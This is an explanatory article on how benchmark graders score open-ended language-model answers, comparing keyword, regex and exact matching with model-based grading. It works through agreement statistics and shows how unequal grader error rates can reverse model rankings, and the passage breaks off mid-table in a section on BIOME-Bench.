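# Keyword matching and model-based grading of open-ended answers: accuracy, cost and two-tier benchmarks

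## Grading open-ended answers and measuring a grader's errors

Developers compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because the right answer is a single letter. Open-ended questions are harder to score because the model writes its own answer, which can run from a phrase to several paragraphs. Expert judgment is the standard for whether such an answer is correct, but experts are too slow and expensive to read every answer from every new model, so most benchmarks use an automatic grader. A grader, broadly, is any procedure that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The cheapest graders check whether the answer contains expected words. More expensive ones use a second language model to judge whether the answer is correct. Both kinds make mistakes, and some kinds of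 mistake distort a comparison of models much more than others.

### Why no answer key is complete

One short question from cell biology is "How does insulin increase the uptake of glucose by muscle cells?" A textbook answer is "Insulin causes the cell to move the glucose transporter GLUT4 from internal vesicles to the cell membrane." GLUT4 is a protein that lets glucose through the membrane, and biologists also call it by its gene name, SLC2A4.

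If that sentence has six places where a writer could choose among four equally good expressions, it has 4⁶ = 4,096 correct versions. Some writers will also reverse the clauses, or mention the proteins PI3K and Akt, which relay the signal from the insulin receptor to the vesicles. A writer can always add another true remark, so the number of correct answers is unlimited and no finite answer key can list them all.

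In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formally define grading as deciding whether a response belongs to a question's set of correct answers. Comparing strings is enough when the set has one member, but for most questions of interest it has many, and nobody can list them efficiently.

Some questions have several right answers that differ in content, not just in wording. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, a survey of question-answering datasets, give the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" Charles X abdicated on 2 August of that year and Louis-Philippe took the throne a week later, so a grader using a key that lists only one of them would mark a correct answer wrong. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when researchers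 read several systems' answers by hand, they found that comparison with a fixed list had severely underestimated the systems' accuracy, mostly because right answers differed in form from the listed ones.

### Reference answers, rubrics and two kinds of grader

Benchmark authors cannot list every correct answer, so they write a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is one answer supplied as correct, such as the textbook sentence about GLUT4. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a good answer to one question must meet. For the insulin question, it might give one point for naming the transporter, two for saying that it moves to the cell surface, and one for saying where it comes from.

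Keyword matching scores an answer by whether it contains the expected words, or by how many of them it contains. In this example, the words might be "GLUT4" and "membrane". Entity matching does the same for named things, usually with a list of synonyms so that "SLC2A4" also counts. Exact match, the strictest variant, accepts an answer only if it equals a reference string after simple clean-up such as ignoring capital letters. A model grader is a language model or trained classifier that checks whether the answer is correct or meets the rubric. In reference-based grading, it also receives the reference answer and only checks whether the two agree.

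Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, checks answers directly when the correct answer has one canonical form or a program can test it. For questions whose valid answers differ in content and presentation, he uses a model grader with a rubric and checks the grader against a human-reviewed sample.

Before measuring any grader's errors, researchers also have to define "correct". In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave their human annotators explicit rules for a trivia test. If the reference answer is "December 20", then "December" is wrong, but "December 20, in Paris" is right as long as the extra detail is not false. Other defensible rules would change every grader's error rate.

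### The grader as a classifier

A grader can be evaluated as a classifier by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, and it can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejects. For example, a keyword matcher without synonyms would reject "SLC2A4 reaches the cell surface". A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. For example, a keyword matcher would accept "Insulin causes the cell to move GLUT4 from the cell membrane to internal vesicles", which contains every keyword but reverses the direction of movement.

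Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Precision depends on the accuracy of the model under test as well as on the grader. If a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, its precision is about 99% when the model is right 90% of the time, but 50% when the model is right 10% of the time. It is therefore safer to describe a grader by its recall, written *r* below, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, written *f*, because neither rate shifts with the model's accuracy alone.

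### Agreement with experts

Many evaluations of graders report only the percentage of answers on which the grader and an expert agree. This percentage is misleading when most answers are correct. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with the experts 70% of the time, even though it identifies no wrong answers. If the model answers 95% correctly, the same grader's agreement rises to 95%.

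Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, then

coefficient = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi share this formula and differ in *e*. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the difference with coins. For kappa, each rater tosses a personal coin, weighted to that rater's own share of positive verdicts. If the expert accepts a share *a* and the grader a share *b*, then *e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For pi, both raters toss the same coin, weighted to the average *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2, so *e* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)².

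For the grader that accepts everything, *a* = 0.70 and *b* = 1. Chance agreement is 0.70 under kappa and 0.745 under pi, which makes kappa exactly 0 and pi −0.18. Pi is lower because it penalises the grader for accepting more than the expert does, whereas kappa includes that leniency in its chance agreement. This is why Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to pi (though one of their appendices labels kappa's chance term as pi's). The gap is usually small. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians agreed on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces, giving a raw agreement of 0.85, a kappa of 0.69 and a pi of 0.68.

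Correcting for chance agreement matters in practice. Thakur and colleagues compared eleven model graders and two string-matching graders with human annotators on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Llama-3 8B agreed with the annotators more than 80% of the time but had a pi of only 0.59. Graders with over 90% raw agreement could still give a model a score more than ten points from the human score. Graders with a pi above 0.80 gave scores within about five points of the human scores.

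Chance correction also has a drawback, because it makes kappa depend on how common each verdict is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare cases with 85% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.70 when "yes" and "no" are about equally common, but 0.32 when most verdicts are "yes". In a third case the raters agree on 90 items out of 100 and kappa is −0.05. Some researchers drop kappa for this reason, as *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does for its deliberately lopsided validation sets. The negative value can be justified, though, because each rater said "no" five times and never to the same item, so nothing in the data suggests that either could spot a wrong answer. Since kappa depends on how common each verdict is, values from an easy benchmark and a hard one are not comparable.

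### From true accuracy to measured score

Let *p* be a model's true accuracy. The answers that the grader accepts come from two groups: right answers, a share *p* of the total, of which it accepts *r*; and wrong answers, a share 1 − *p*, of which it accepts *f*. Adding them gives

measured score = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression. Epidemiologists have long used it for imperfect screening tests. It can be rearranged as *f* + (*r* − *f*)·*p*, which is a straight line in *p*. A model that is always wrong scores *f*, and a perfect model scores only *r*.

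The measured score is therefore too high for models whose true accuracy *p* is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *r*) and too low for models above it. In Lee and colleagues' example, the grader accepts 90% of right answers (*r* = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.3), which puts this threshold at 0.75. For a strict matcher with *r* = 0.78 and *f* = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.04, so the matcher understates the accuracy of nearly every model worth testing.

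### When the weaker model ranks first

A grader that makes errors can still rank two models correctly. If it accepts right answers at the same rate *r* and wrong answers at the same rate *f* for both models, the measured gap between their scores equals (*r* − *f*) times the true gap. The measured gap is smaller, but the ranking stays the same as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The ranking can be wrong when the rates differ between models, as they do when only one model writes in the style of the answer key.

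| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, *p* | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Share of right answers accepted, *r* | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted, *f* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Right answers accepted, per 1,000 questions | 546 | 570 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 questions | 3 | 4 |
| Measured score | 0.549 | 0.574 |

Model A is ten points better than model B but scores two and a half points lower. If the grader had accepted 78% of right answers from both models, the scores would have been 0.549 and 0.472, both much too low but in the right order. Grading errors therefore harm a leaderboard more when their rates differ between models than when they are the same for all. A moderate difference in recall is enough to reverse the order. When the grader's recall is 0.95 for B, it only has to fall below about 0.82 for A.

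The usual quality checks would not catch this, because the grader's precision is above 99% for both models. Pooled over both, its raw agreement with experts is 90% and its pi is 0.80. A longer test would not help either, because extra questions reduce sampling noise but not the grader's error. If the two models' results are independent, B comes out ahead in roughly 87% of tests with 1,000 questions and in nearly all tests with 10,000. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found the same with model graders on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. The rate at which a single grader's ranking flipped stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 even when more answers were drawn from each model.

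Thakur and colleagues' trivia data contain a real reversal. The table gives percentage scores for five of their nine models. "Contains" accepts an answer if any reference answer occurs in it.

| Model | Human verdict | Contains | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50 | 70.00 | 58.25 |
| Llama-2 70B, base | 83.75 | 68.00 | 63.75 |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 72.75 | 60.00 | 56.00 |
| Llama-2 70B, chat | 72.25 | 59.50 | 36.25 |
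| Llama-2 13B, chat | 56.50 | 46.25 | 0.25 |

Exact match ranks Llama-2 70B above GPT-4 Turbo, although humans rated GPT-4 Turbo almost eight points higher. If false positives are negligible, exact match accepted about 76% of Llama's correct answers and 64% of GPT-4 Turbo's, enough of a difference to reverse the order. In the last row, exact match accepted only one of the model's 400 answers, while humans marked 226 correct.

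"Contains" also scores all nine models too low, by between 10 and 22 points. But it is low by a broadly similar proportion for each model, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, compared with 0.67 for exact match. That is as high as the correlation for GPT-4 Turbo as a grader. Somebody could have used "contains" to choose between two models, even though it underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by more than twenty points.

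Public leaderboards have had the same problem. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a user noticed that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a suspiciously low mathematics score. The leaderboard team replied in ChuckMcSneed's thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that the model had not put its answers in the expected closing sentence, and that the grader did not count correct answers in any other format. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) announced a re-scoring of all 3,751 models with a better answer checker. According to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places overall. The rankings changed because some models gained more than others.

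Model graders can also rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but two model graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points worse. Both graders were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they were much poorer with Gemma's answers, where *r* − *f* was 0.09 and 0.18, than with Qwen's, where it was 0.38 and 0.53. These graders are unusually weak, so the size of the reversal is probably not typical.

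The difference *r* − *f* is called Youden's J. When a grader has the same error rates for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by J. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy* that graders be chosen by J. In their simulations, choosing by J identified the best of three graders for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. But each simulated grader had the same error rates for every model, which is not true in Fiedler's biology data. Fiedler asks evaluators to estimate J separately for each model and report the difference with a confidence interval, which requires expert verdicts on answers from every model compared.

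## How keyword and entity matching works, and the correct answers it rejects

Most matching programs grade an answer in a few steps, any of which can make them reject a correct answer. They extract the final answer from the model's response, normalise it, compare it with the reference answer and, if the comparison produces a number, apply a threshold. Exact match and "contains", the two string-matching graders in the trivia comparison, follow these steps.

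### Extracting the final answer

A model may write a page of working before it gives its answer, so the program has to find the answer before checking it. Benchmark authors usually tell the model to finish with a fixed phrase, then search for that phrase with a regular expression, or regex, which describes a pattern of characters. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 models to finish with "Final answer: X". Their pattern was `Final answer:\s*(.+)`, which finds those words, skips any spaces and keeps the rest of the line.

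Many models phrase the ending differently, so programs often try several patterns in turn. For MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the standard code first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. According to *ABCD* (2026), if earlier patterns fail, the code takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone, which could be the "I" in "I am fairly sure". *ABCD* instead searches for the full text of each option and picks one at random if the model gives no answer, so a model that never answers would score about 10% on ten-option questions.

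*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses five regex patterns to find the chosen letter in responses to multiple-choice tests. The last pattern accepts a letter and a full stop at the start of a line, so it could also match a response that begins by copying out the options. A small language model also extracts the letter from each response, and the regex result counts only when the model returns no letter.

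Estimates of how often extraction works vary widely. *xFinder* (2024) tested the patterns in three evaluation packages, LM Eval Harness, OpenCompass and UltraEval, and found that they extracted the right string from 81%, 79% and 57% of outputs on one set of tasks, and from 68%, 74% and 40% on a second. The paper proposes a trained extractor, which reached 97% on the first set, so there was no reason to improve the patterns. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a manual check of 100 outputs from each model found that the regex had worked in at least 98% of them. The questionnaires had a fixed set of answer options, which is one of the easiest cases for extraction.

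### Normalising and comparing

The usual clean-up, which comes from the 2016 reading test SQuAD, puts everything in lower case and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". This can corrupt scientific answers by turning "vitamin A" into "vitamin" and "1.5" into "15". It can also leave two spellings of the same term unmatched. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, gives the example of "s-block", which becomes "sblock" and so does not match "s block".

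To illustrate the comparison rules, suppose the reference answer to the insulin question is "GLUT4 moves from internal vesicles to the cell membrane" and a model writes "GLUT4 travels to the cell surface from internal vesicles", which is correct. After normalisation, the answer has *n* = 8 words and the reference has *m* = 8, and they share *c* = 6 words in any order. The longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, is "glut4 from internal vesicles", which has length *L* = 4. The keywords are "GLUT4", "vesicles" and "membrane".

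| Rule | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the strings are equal, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Substring match | 1 if the answer contains the whole reference, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Keyword recall | keywords found / keywords listed | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Token F1 | 2*c* / (*n* + *m*) | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L | 2*L* / (*n* + *m*) | 8/16 = 0.50 |

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of *c*/*n* and *c*/*m*. Programmers call these precision and recall, but here they are shares of words and don't measure the grader's error rates. If there are several reference answers, the program keeps the highest score. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE-L in 2004 to evaluate summaries. The table gives its common balanced form.

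Grading with token F1 or ROUGE-L requires a threshold score for accepting an answer. At 0.5, the true answer in the example passes on both metrics, and at 0.6 it fails on ROUGE-L. No threshold on either metric can accept the true answer and reject the false answer "GLUT4 moves from the cell membrane to internal vesicles", because the false one scores higher on both, with 1.00 on token F1 and 0.63 on ROUGE-L.

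Both rules also penalise long answers. When the answer contains the whole reference, each score becomes 2*m* / (*n* + *m*), which is below 0.5 if the answer is more than three times as long as the reference. In one of Kamalloo and colleagues' examples, the reference is "1995" and the answer is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". The answer has seven words after normalisation, so it scores 0.25.

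Entity matching can use database numbers instead of a list of synonyms. In the Gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, "GLUT4", "SLC2A4" and "solute carrier family 2 member 4" all lead to entry number 6517. The program looks up the names in the answer and in the reference and compares their numbers, usually by keyword recall. The lookup can go wrong because the same gene has a different number in mice, and because gene symbols such as CAT and REST look like ordinary words after lower-casing.

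For mathematics, a program can parse both answers as expressions and test whether they are equal, so that "1/2" matches "0.5". Math-Verify, the checker that Hugging Face built for its leaderboard, uses this method, called symbolic equivalence.

### Why benchmark authors still use matching

Matching costs almost nothing, since a laptop can compare thousands of short answers in a second without a graphics card or paid service. It also gives the same answer the same score every time. Model graders are harder to preserve. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used a version of GPT-3.5 as a grader that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat that part of their experiment, although anybody can still run their string matching.

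A matching rule is also easy to audit because a reader can see why it rejected an answer. A developer who finds a fault in the rule can correct it for every model at once. Hugging Face finished re-scoring its whole leaderboard three weeks after it announced Math-Verify.

Matching seldom accepts a wrong answer on short factual questions. In Wang and colleagues' data from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, matching wrongly accepted 1.1% of all answers and wrongly rejected 14.7%. These errors lower nearly all scores.

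### Failed extraction and failed comparison

A matcher rejects a correct answer either because it fails to extract the answer from the response or because it extracts the answer but doesn't count it as correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured these two errors separately on 15 tests, using models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. They scored the extracted answers by exact match with the correct letter for multiple choice, ROUGE-L for context extraction, where the model has to quote the answer from a passage, and Math-Verify for mathematics.

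The regex grader correctly graded 88.8% of multiple-choice answers, 87.3% of mathematics answers and 73.0% of context-extraction answers. The paper's main table covers 13 models from the Llama-3, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 families. Regex grading scored all 13 too low on context extraction, by 12 to 31 points, and on mathematics, by 5 to 30 points. On multiple choice, the error ranged from 0.3 points too high to 23.8 points too low. The table below gives selected cases. Its rank changes are averages over several tests, in a ranking of 36 models.

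| Model | Kind of test | Change in score | From extraction | From comparison | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Context extraction | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | down 1.5 |
| Llama-3 1B | Context extraction | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 | down 1.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | Context extraction | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | up 6.5 |
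| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |

Failed comparison caused most of the loss for most of these models. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always produced the closing phrase on context extraction but still lost 12 to 31 points, often because they put a wordy answer after it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use a default threshold of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, and extra words can easily push an answer's ROUGE-L score below that.

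The worst case of failed extraction is Llama-3 70B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The program could not find an answer in 92% of its responses. Its score fell by 73 points, 71.5 of them because of extraction. The smaller Llama-3 8B fell by only 20 points on the same problems. But a high failure rate does not always lower the score much, because many of the responses the program cannot read are wrong anyway. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, the program could not read 93% of Gemma-3 1B's responses, but the model lost credit for only two problems.

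A model's change in rank depends on how the other models' scores change. Llama-3 70B rose six or seven places on context extraction despite losing 18 points, because many other models lost more. On multiple choice, Gemma-3 4B's score barely changed, but it rose about six places as other models' scores fell.

Qwen-3 32B lost 23 points when its letter answers were compared with the correct letters, probably because the pattern keeps everything on the line after "Final answer:". If a model puts the letter in bold or adds the option's text, the extracted string is more than the letter, and exact match rejects it. A narrower pattern could have picked out the letter, so the split between the two kinds of failure depends partly on how the researchers wrote the pattern.

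Some of these errors are easy to prevent. In one of the paper's examples, Falcon-3 7B correctly answers 45 to a geometry problem but puts the number in a LaTeX box, and the grader marks it wrong. Math-Verify can read LaTeX, so this looks more like a fault in the set-up than a limit of symbolic comparison. The study tests a plausible regex pipeline adapted from a popular package, and a more careful one would probably reject fewer correct answers.

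*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, says that researchers could design the best regex for each model, but that the work is too tedious to be worthwhile when a model grader correlates above 96% with human judgments. A benchmark author willing to do this work might disagree, particularly for multiple-choice questions.

### Labels made by a model

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to judge whether each response was correct, given the question and reference answer. Eleven people then labelled a random sample, and 97.5% of their 3,212 annotations agreed with the model's. The researchers attributed 19% of the 80 disagreements to human misreading and 17% to misreading by the model. Most of the others involved ambiguous or long-winded answers.

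Labels made by a model may favour model graders, which could make the same mistakes. The same labels were used to train the small grader that the paper proposes. This could distort comparisons between model graders that differ by two or three points, but it matters much less for the regex results. If 2.5% of the labels are wrong and every error counts against the regex, that explains an average loss of 2.5 points, a tenth of what Qwen-3 32B lost on multiple choice.

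The human check reports agreement for each test but not for each answering model, so the labels could still have favored Qwen. Human labels from *EuroLLM-22B*, which shares some authors with *BERT-as-a-Judge*, make this less likely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, regex grading put Gemma-3 27B ahead of Qwen-3 32B, but both the human labels and a model grader put Qwen ahead.

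Some benchmarks are less sensitive. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved the program that extracted answers from Korean responses and scored the models again. The rankings within each category hardly changed, apart from a correction to Gemma-3 4B's position. The improved program's failure rate was still only guaranteed to be below 15% for each model.

### Earlier results on factual questions

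Matching also rejected correct answers from earlier models. Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 questions from Natural Questions and had people judge 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two annotators disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third settled those cases. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment, which moved it from last place to a tie for fourth.

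The researchers also ran InstructGPT with 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt. Its exact-match score rose 21 points to 33.9%, but its accuracy as judged by humans rose by only about four. Most of the exact-match gain came from the model learning to answer in the short style of the answer key. Across all 12 systems, the exact-match ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human ranking (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and the token F1 ranking had a correlation of 0.37.

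Exact match rejected 493 correct answers. Half of them expressed the reference answer in other words, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". A fifth came from questions with many possible answers, such as one that asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, where the answer key did not include the Postal Service. Another 15% differed from the reference in level of detail, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". For the remaining 14% or so, the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong.

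Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale with five systems. One was DPR + FiD, an older system that retrieves passages and writes a short answer. The others were chatbots or language models from 2022 and 2023. These newer systems write longer answers, so the researchers used substring match for them and exact match for DPR + FiD. TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions.

| System | Natural Questions, human | Natural Questions, matching | TriviaQA, human | TriviaQA, matching |
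|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 82.1 |
| DPR + FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 81.5 | 73.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 78.4 | 71.0 |

On Natural Questions, people rated ChatGPT-3.5 four points above DPR + FiD, but matching put it one point below, because matching accepted 85% of DPR + FiD's correct answers and only 76% of ChatGPT-3.5's. On TriviaQA, matching accepted between 89.9% and 90.8% of the correct answers from each of the five systems and ranked the systems in the same order as people did, although it scored each one about eight points too low.

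The table doesn't support so strong a conclusion as Wang and colleagues' claim that the two rankings "diverge significantly". Only one pair of neighbours changed places, and with 3,020 questions the one-point gap in their matching scores could be chance. The four-point gap in their human scores is too large to be chance. So matching missed a real difference between the two systems, but its scores are not good evidence that the system with the lower human score is better.

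*CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about local knowledge, also suggests that string overlap ranks systems better than these failures imply. On its text questions, ROUGE-L scores for whole systems had a correlation above 0.85 with human judgment. Model graders had an even higher correlation. They were also the most reliable on single answers, though their correlation there was only about 0.6 to 0.8.

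Substring match suits short factual answers such as names and years, which a longer response can easily contain word for word. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested it on questions from five MMLU subjects after removing the answer options. The reference was the text of the correct option, which a model is unlikely to reproduce word for word without seeing the options. The accuracy measured by substring match differed from the human estimate by 13.3 points in anatomy, 13.8 in chemistry and 22.8 in philosophy. The average difference across all five subjects was 16.8 points, compared with 4.5 when GPT-4 graded the answers. All the answers came from one model, Llama-2 13B, so the experiment cannot show whether the error would change a ranking of models.

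### Longer lists of accepted answers

One way to fix failed matches is to list more accepted answers, which works well for names. A database can supply a gene's synonyms or the spellings of a person's name, and the program stays fast and repeatable. But Kamalloo and colleagues point out that databases rarely contain numerical answers or common phrases. A list of names also can't cover every way to describe GLUT4's movement to the cell surface.

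Authors can also write the accepted answers as regular expressions, which cover variations in word order and punctuation, as in CuratedTREC, a set of older factual questions. Kamalloo and colleagues ran seven systems on 444 of its questions and found that the rankings from regular expressions matched those from human grading, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The scores were still 9.9 points too low on average, though this gap was much smaller than the 24-point average for plain exact match on Natural Questions, which has different questions.

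A third method is to have people read the answers that the matcher rejected and add the correct ones to the key. This fixes the scores of the systems whose answers they read. The next model's answers will be worded differently, so somebody has to repeat the work or accept that the key favours older systems.

Some types of answer need a model grader more than others. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) gave the answers that exact match had rejected to a model grader, which accepted more than half of them for every type except dates. It accepted the highest shares for job titles and places, but it was more lenient than people on job titles, so some of those acceptances are probably mistakes.

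### Stricter output formats

Another possible remedy for failed extraction is to demand a stricter format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this with three sets of instructions. "Strict" allowed only "Final answer: X", "soft" let the model reason first, and "free" set no format. The scores below are percentages averaged over all 36 models.

| Test | Strict | Soft | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
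| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.1 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| MATH | 49.3 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 48.4 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 71.3 | 76.5 | 86.7 |
| MMLU | 59.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |

The strict format makes answers easier to read, but it lowered scores on GSM8K by 30 points because it left the models no room to work through the problem. On MMLU the drop was under three points, so a strict format is easier to justify for multiple choice. Even the soft format lowered scores by ten points on CoQA, where it also required an exact quotation from the passage. Part of that drop may come from the labelling model, if it accepted full sentences more readily than short quotations.

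Multiple-choice tests can avoid extraction. The program appends each option to the question and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This always yields a valid answer, but it prevents the model from reasoning first. The average MMLU score fell to 39.9 under this method, 22 points below the soft format.

The soft format keeps the reasoning, but the matcher cannot read some models' answers, as happened with Llama-3 70B on MATH. Instruction-tuned models, the versions trained for chat, can have this problem even when their base versions do not. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, Hugging Face's team told SandInTheDunes that the low Qwen2.5 mathematics score on its leaderboard was one such case.

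Some researchers think a model should lose points for ignoring the required format. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts extraction failures as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that formatting belongs in tests of instruction-following, and that bold type should not affect a knowledge score. Keeping formatting out of the score makes more sense for a science benchmark, whose users want to know whether the model understands the science. Authors who prefer to count extraction failures as wrong can publish the failure rate next to the score, so that readers can separate formatting errors from wrong answers.

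## Wrong science that contains the right words

A scientific answer is correct only if its claims are true, including the relations, directions, quantities and conditions they state. Keyword matching checks only whether certain terms appear. This is usually enough for short factual questions, where matching seldom accepts a wrong answer. A model explaining how a drug works can make many more kinds of error while still using the expected terms.

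### One true claim and six false ones

Aspirin makes blood clot less easily by disabling COX-1, an enzyme that platelets use when they clump together. Suppose the reference answer is "Aspirin inhibits COX-1, which reduces clotting for several days", and the keywords are "aspirin", "COX-1" and "clotting". The table gives the keyword recall and token F1 of six false versions and one correct paraphrase.

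| Change | Answer | Keyword recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation (roles swapped) | COX-1 inhibits aspirin, which reduces clotting for several days. | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Direction | Aspirin inhibits COX-1, which increases clotting for several days. | 3/3 | 0.89 |
| Negation | Aspirin inhibits COX-1, which never reduces clotting. | 3/3 | 0.75 |
| Quantity | Aspirin inhibits COX-1, which reduces clotting for several minutes. | 3/3 | 0.89 |
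| Condition | With warfarin but not alone, aspirin inhibits COX-1, which reduces clotting for several days. | 3/3 | 0.78 |
| Causal order | Aspirin reduces clotting for several days, which inhibits COX-1. | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| None (correct paraphrase) | Acetylsalicylic acid blocks cyclooxygenase 1, so blood coagulates less readily for most of a week. | 0/3 | 0.09 |

Every false version gets full marks on keyword recall, while the correct paraphrase gets zero. The two false versions that rearrange the reference answer's words also get a perfect token F1 score, as the reversed claim about GLUT4 did.

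Keyword recall depends only on which keywords occur in an answer. Three keywords allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and all answers with the same combination get the same score. The true claim and the six false ones share a combination, so no threshold can separate them. *BIOME-Bench* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a molecular biology benchmark, records each interaction in six fields: the source molecule and its state, the target molecule and its state, the relation, and the condition under which it holds. A list of keywords might keep the two molecules' names, but it loses which one acts on the other.

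Adding "inhibits" and "reduces" to the keywords would catch the version with the wrong direction. But the other five false versions contain both words, and the longer list would penalise more correct answers, such as those that say "blocks". A synonym list would help match the paraphrase, since "acetylsalicylic acid" and "cyclooxygenase 1" are standard names, but the false versions would still get full marks. Real answers can also differ this much in wording. *CRISS* (2026), which describes a chatbot for cancer registrars, gives the example of "Bladder NOS" and "C67.9", which mean the same tumour site.

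Longer texts have the same problem. *ENGRAM* (2025), a paper on memory for chatbots, treats token F1 as a secondary measure because it misses factual errors such as "March" for "February" in a birth date. The two sentences in that example share three of their five words, so their token F1 is 0.60, which would pass a threshold of 0.5. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test, GO FIGURE, in which researchers inserted errors into reference summaries. ROUGE sometimes scored the more corrupted summaries higher.

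Some metrics compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, instead of words. They handle synonyms better, but *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, warns that they can also give high scores to false content. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) took science answers from Reddit and made them false by negating a statement or swapping an entity. In a preliminary analysis, BERTScore, a common embedding metric, stayed above 0.85 for answers that reversed the facts. BERTScores are often high even for loosely related text unless researchers rescale them, so the exact figure matters less than the metric's failure to penalize the reversals.

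### BIOME-Bench's test of a grader

A good grader should accept rewording but penalise a changed claim. Wei and colleagues tested for both on their explanation task, in which a model receives a biological pathway and a list of altered genes, proteins and chemicals and must explain how they interact. They made two versions of each reference answer. The first was reworded but kept the same entities, relations and causal meaning. The second still read fluently, but key entities, relations or both were replaced. The grader scored both versions from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including "hallucination", where a high score means the answer contains little invented content.

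| Criterion | Reworded answer | Corrupted answer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype coverage | 4.66 | 3.44 | 26.2% |
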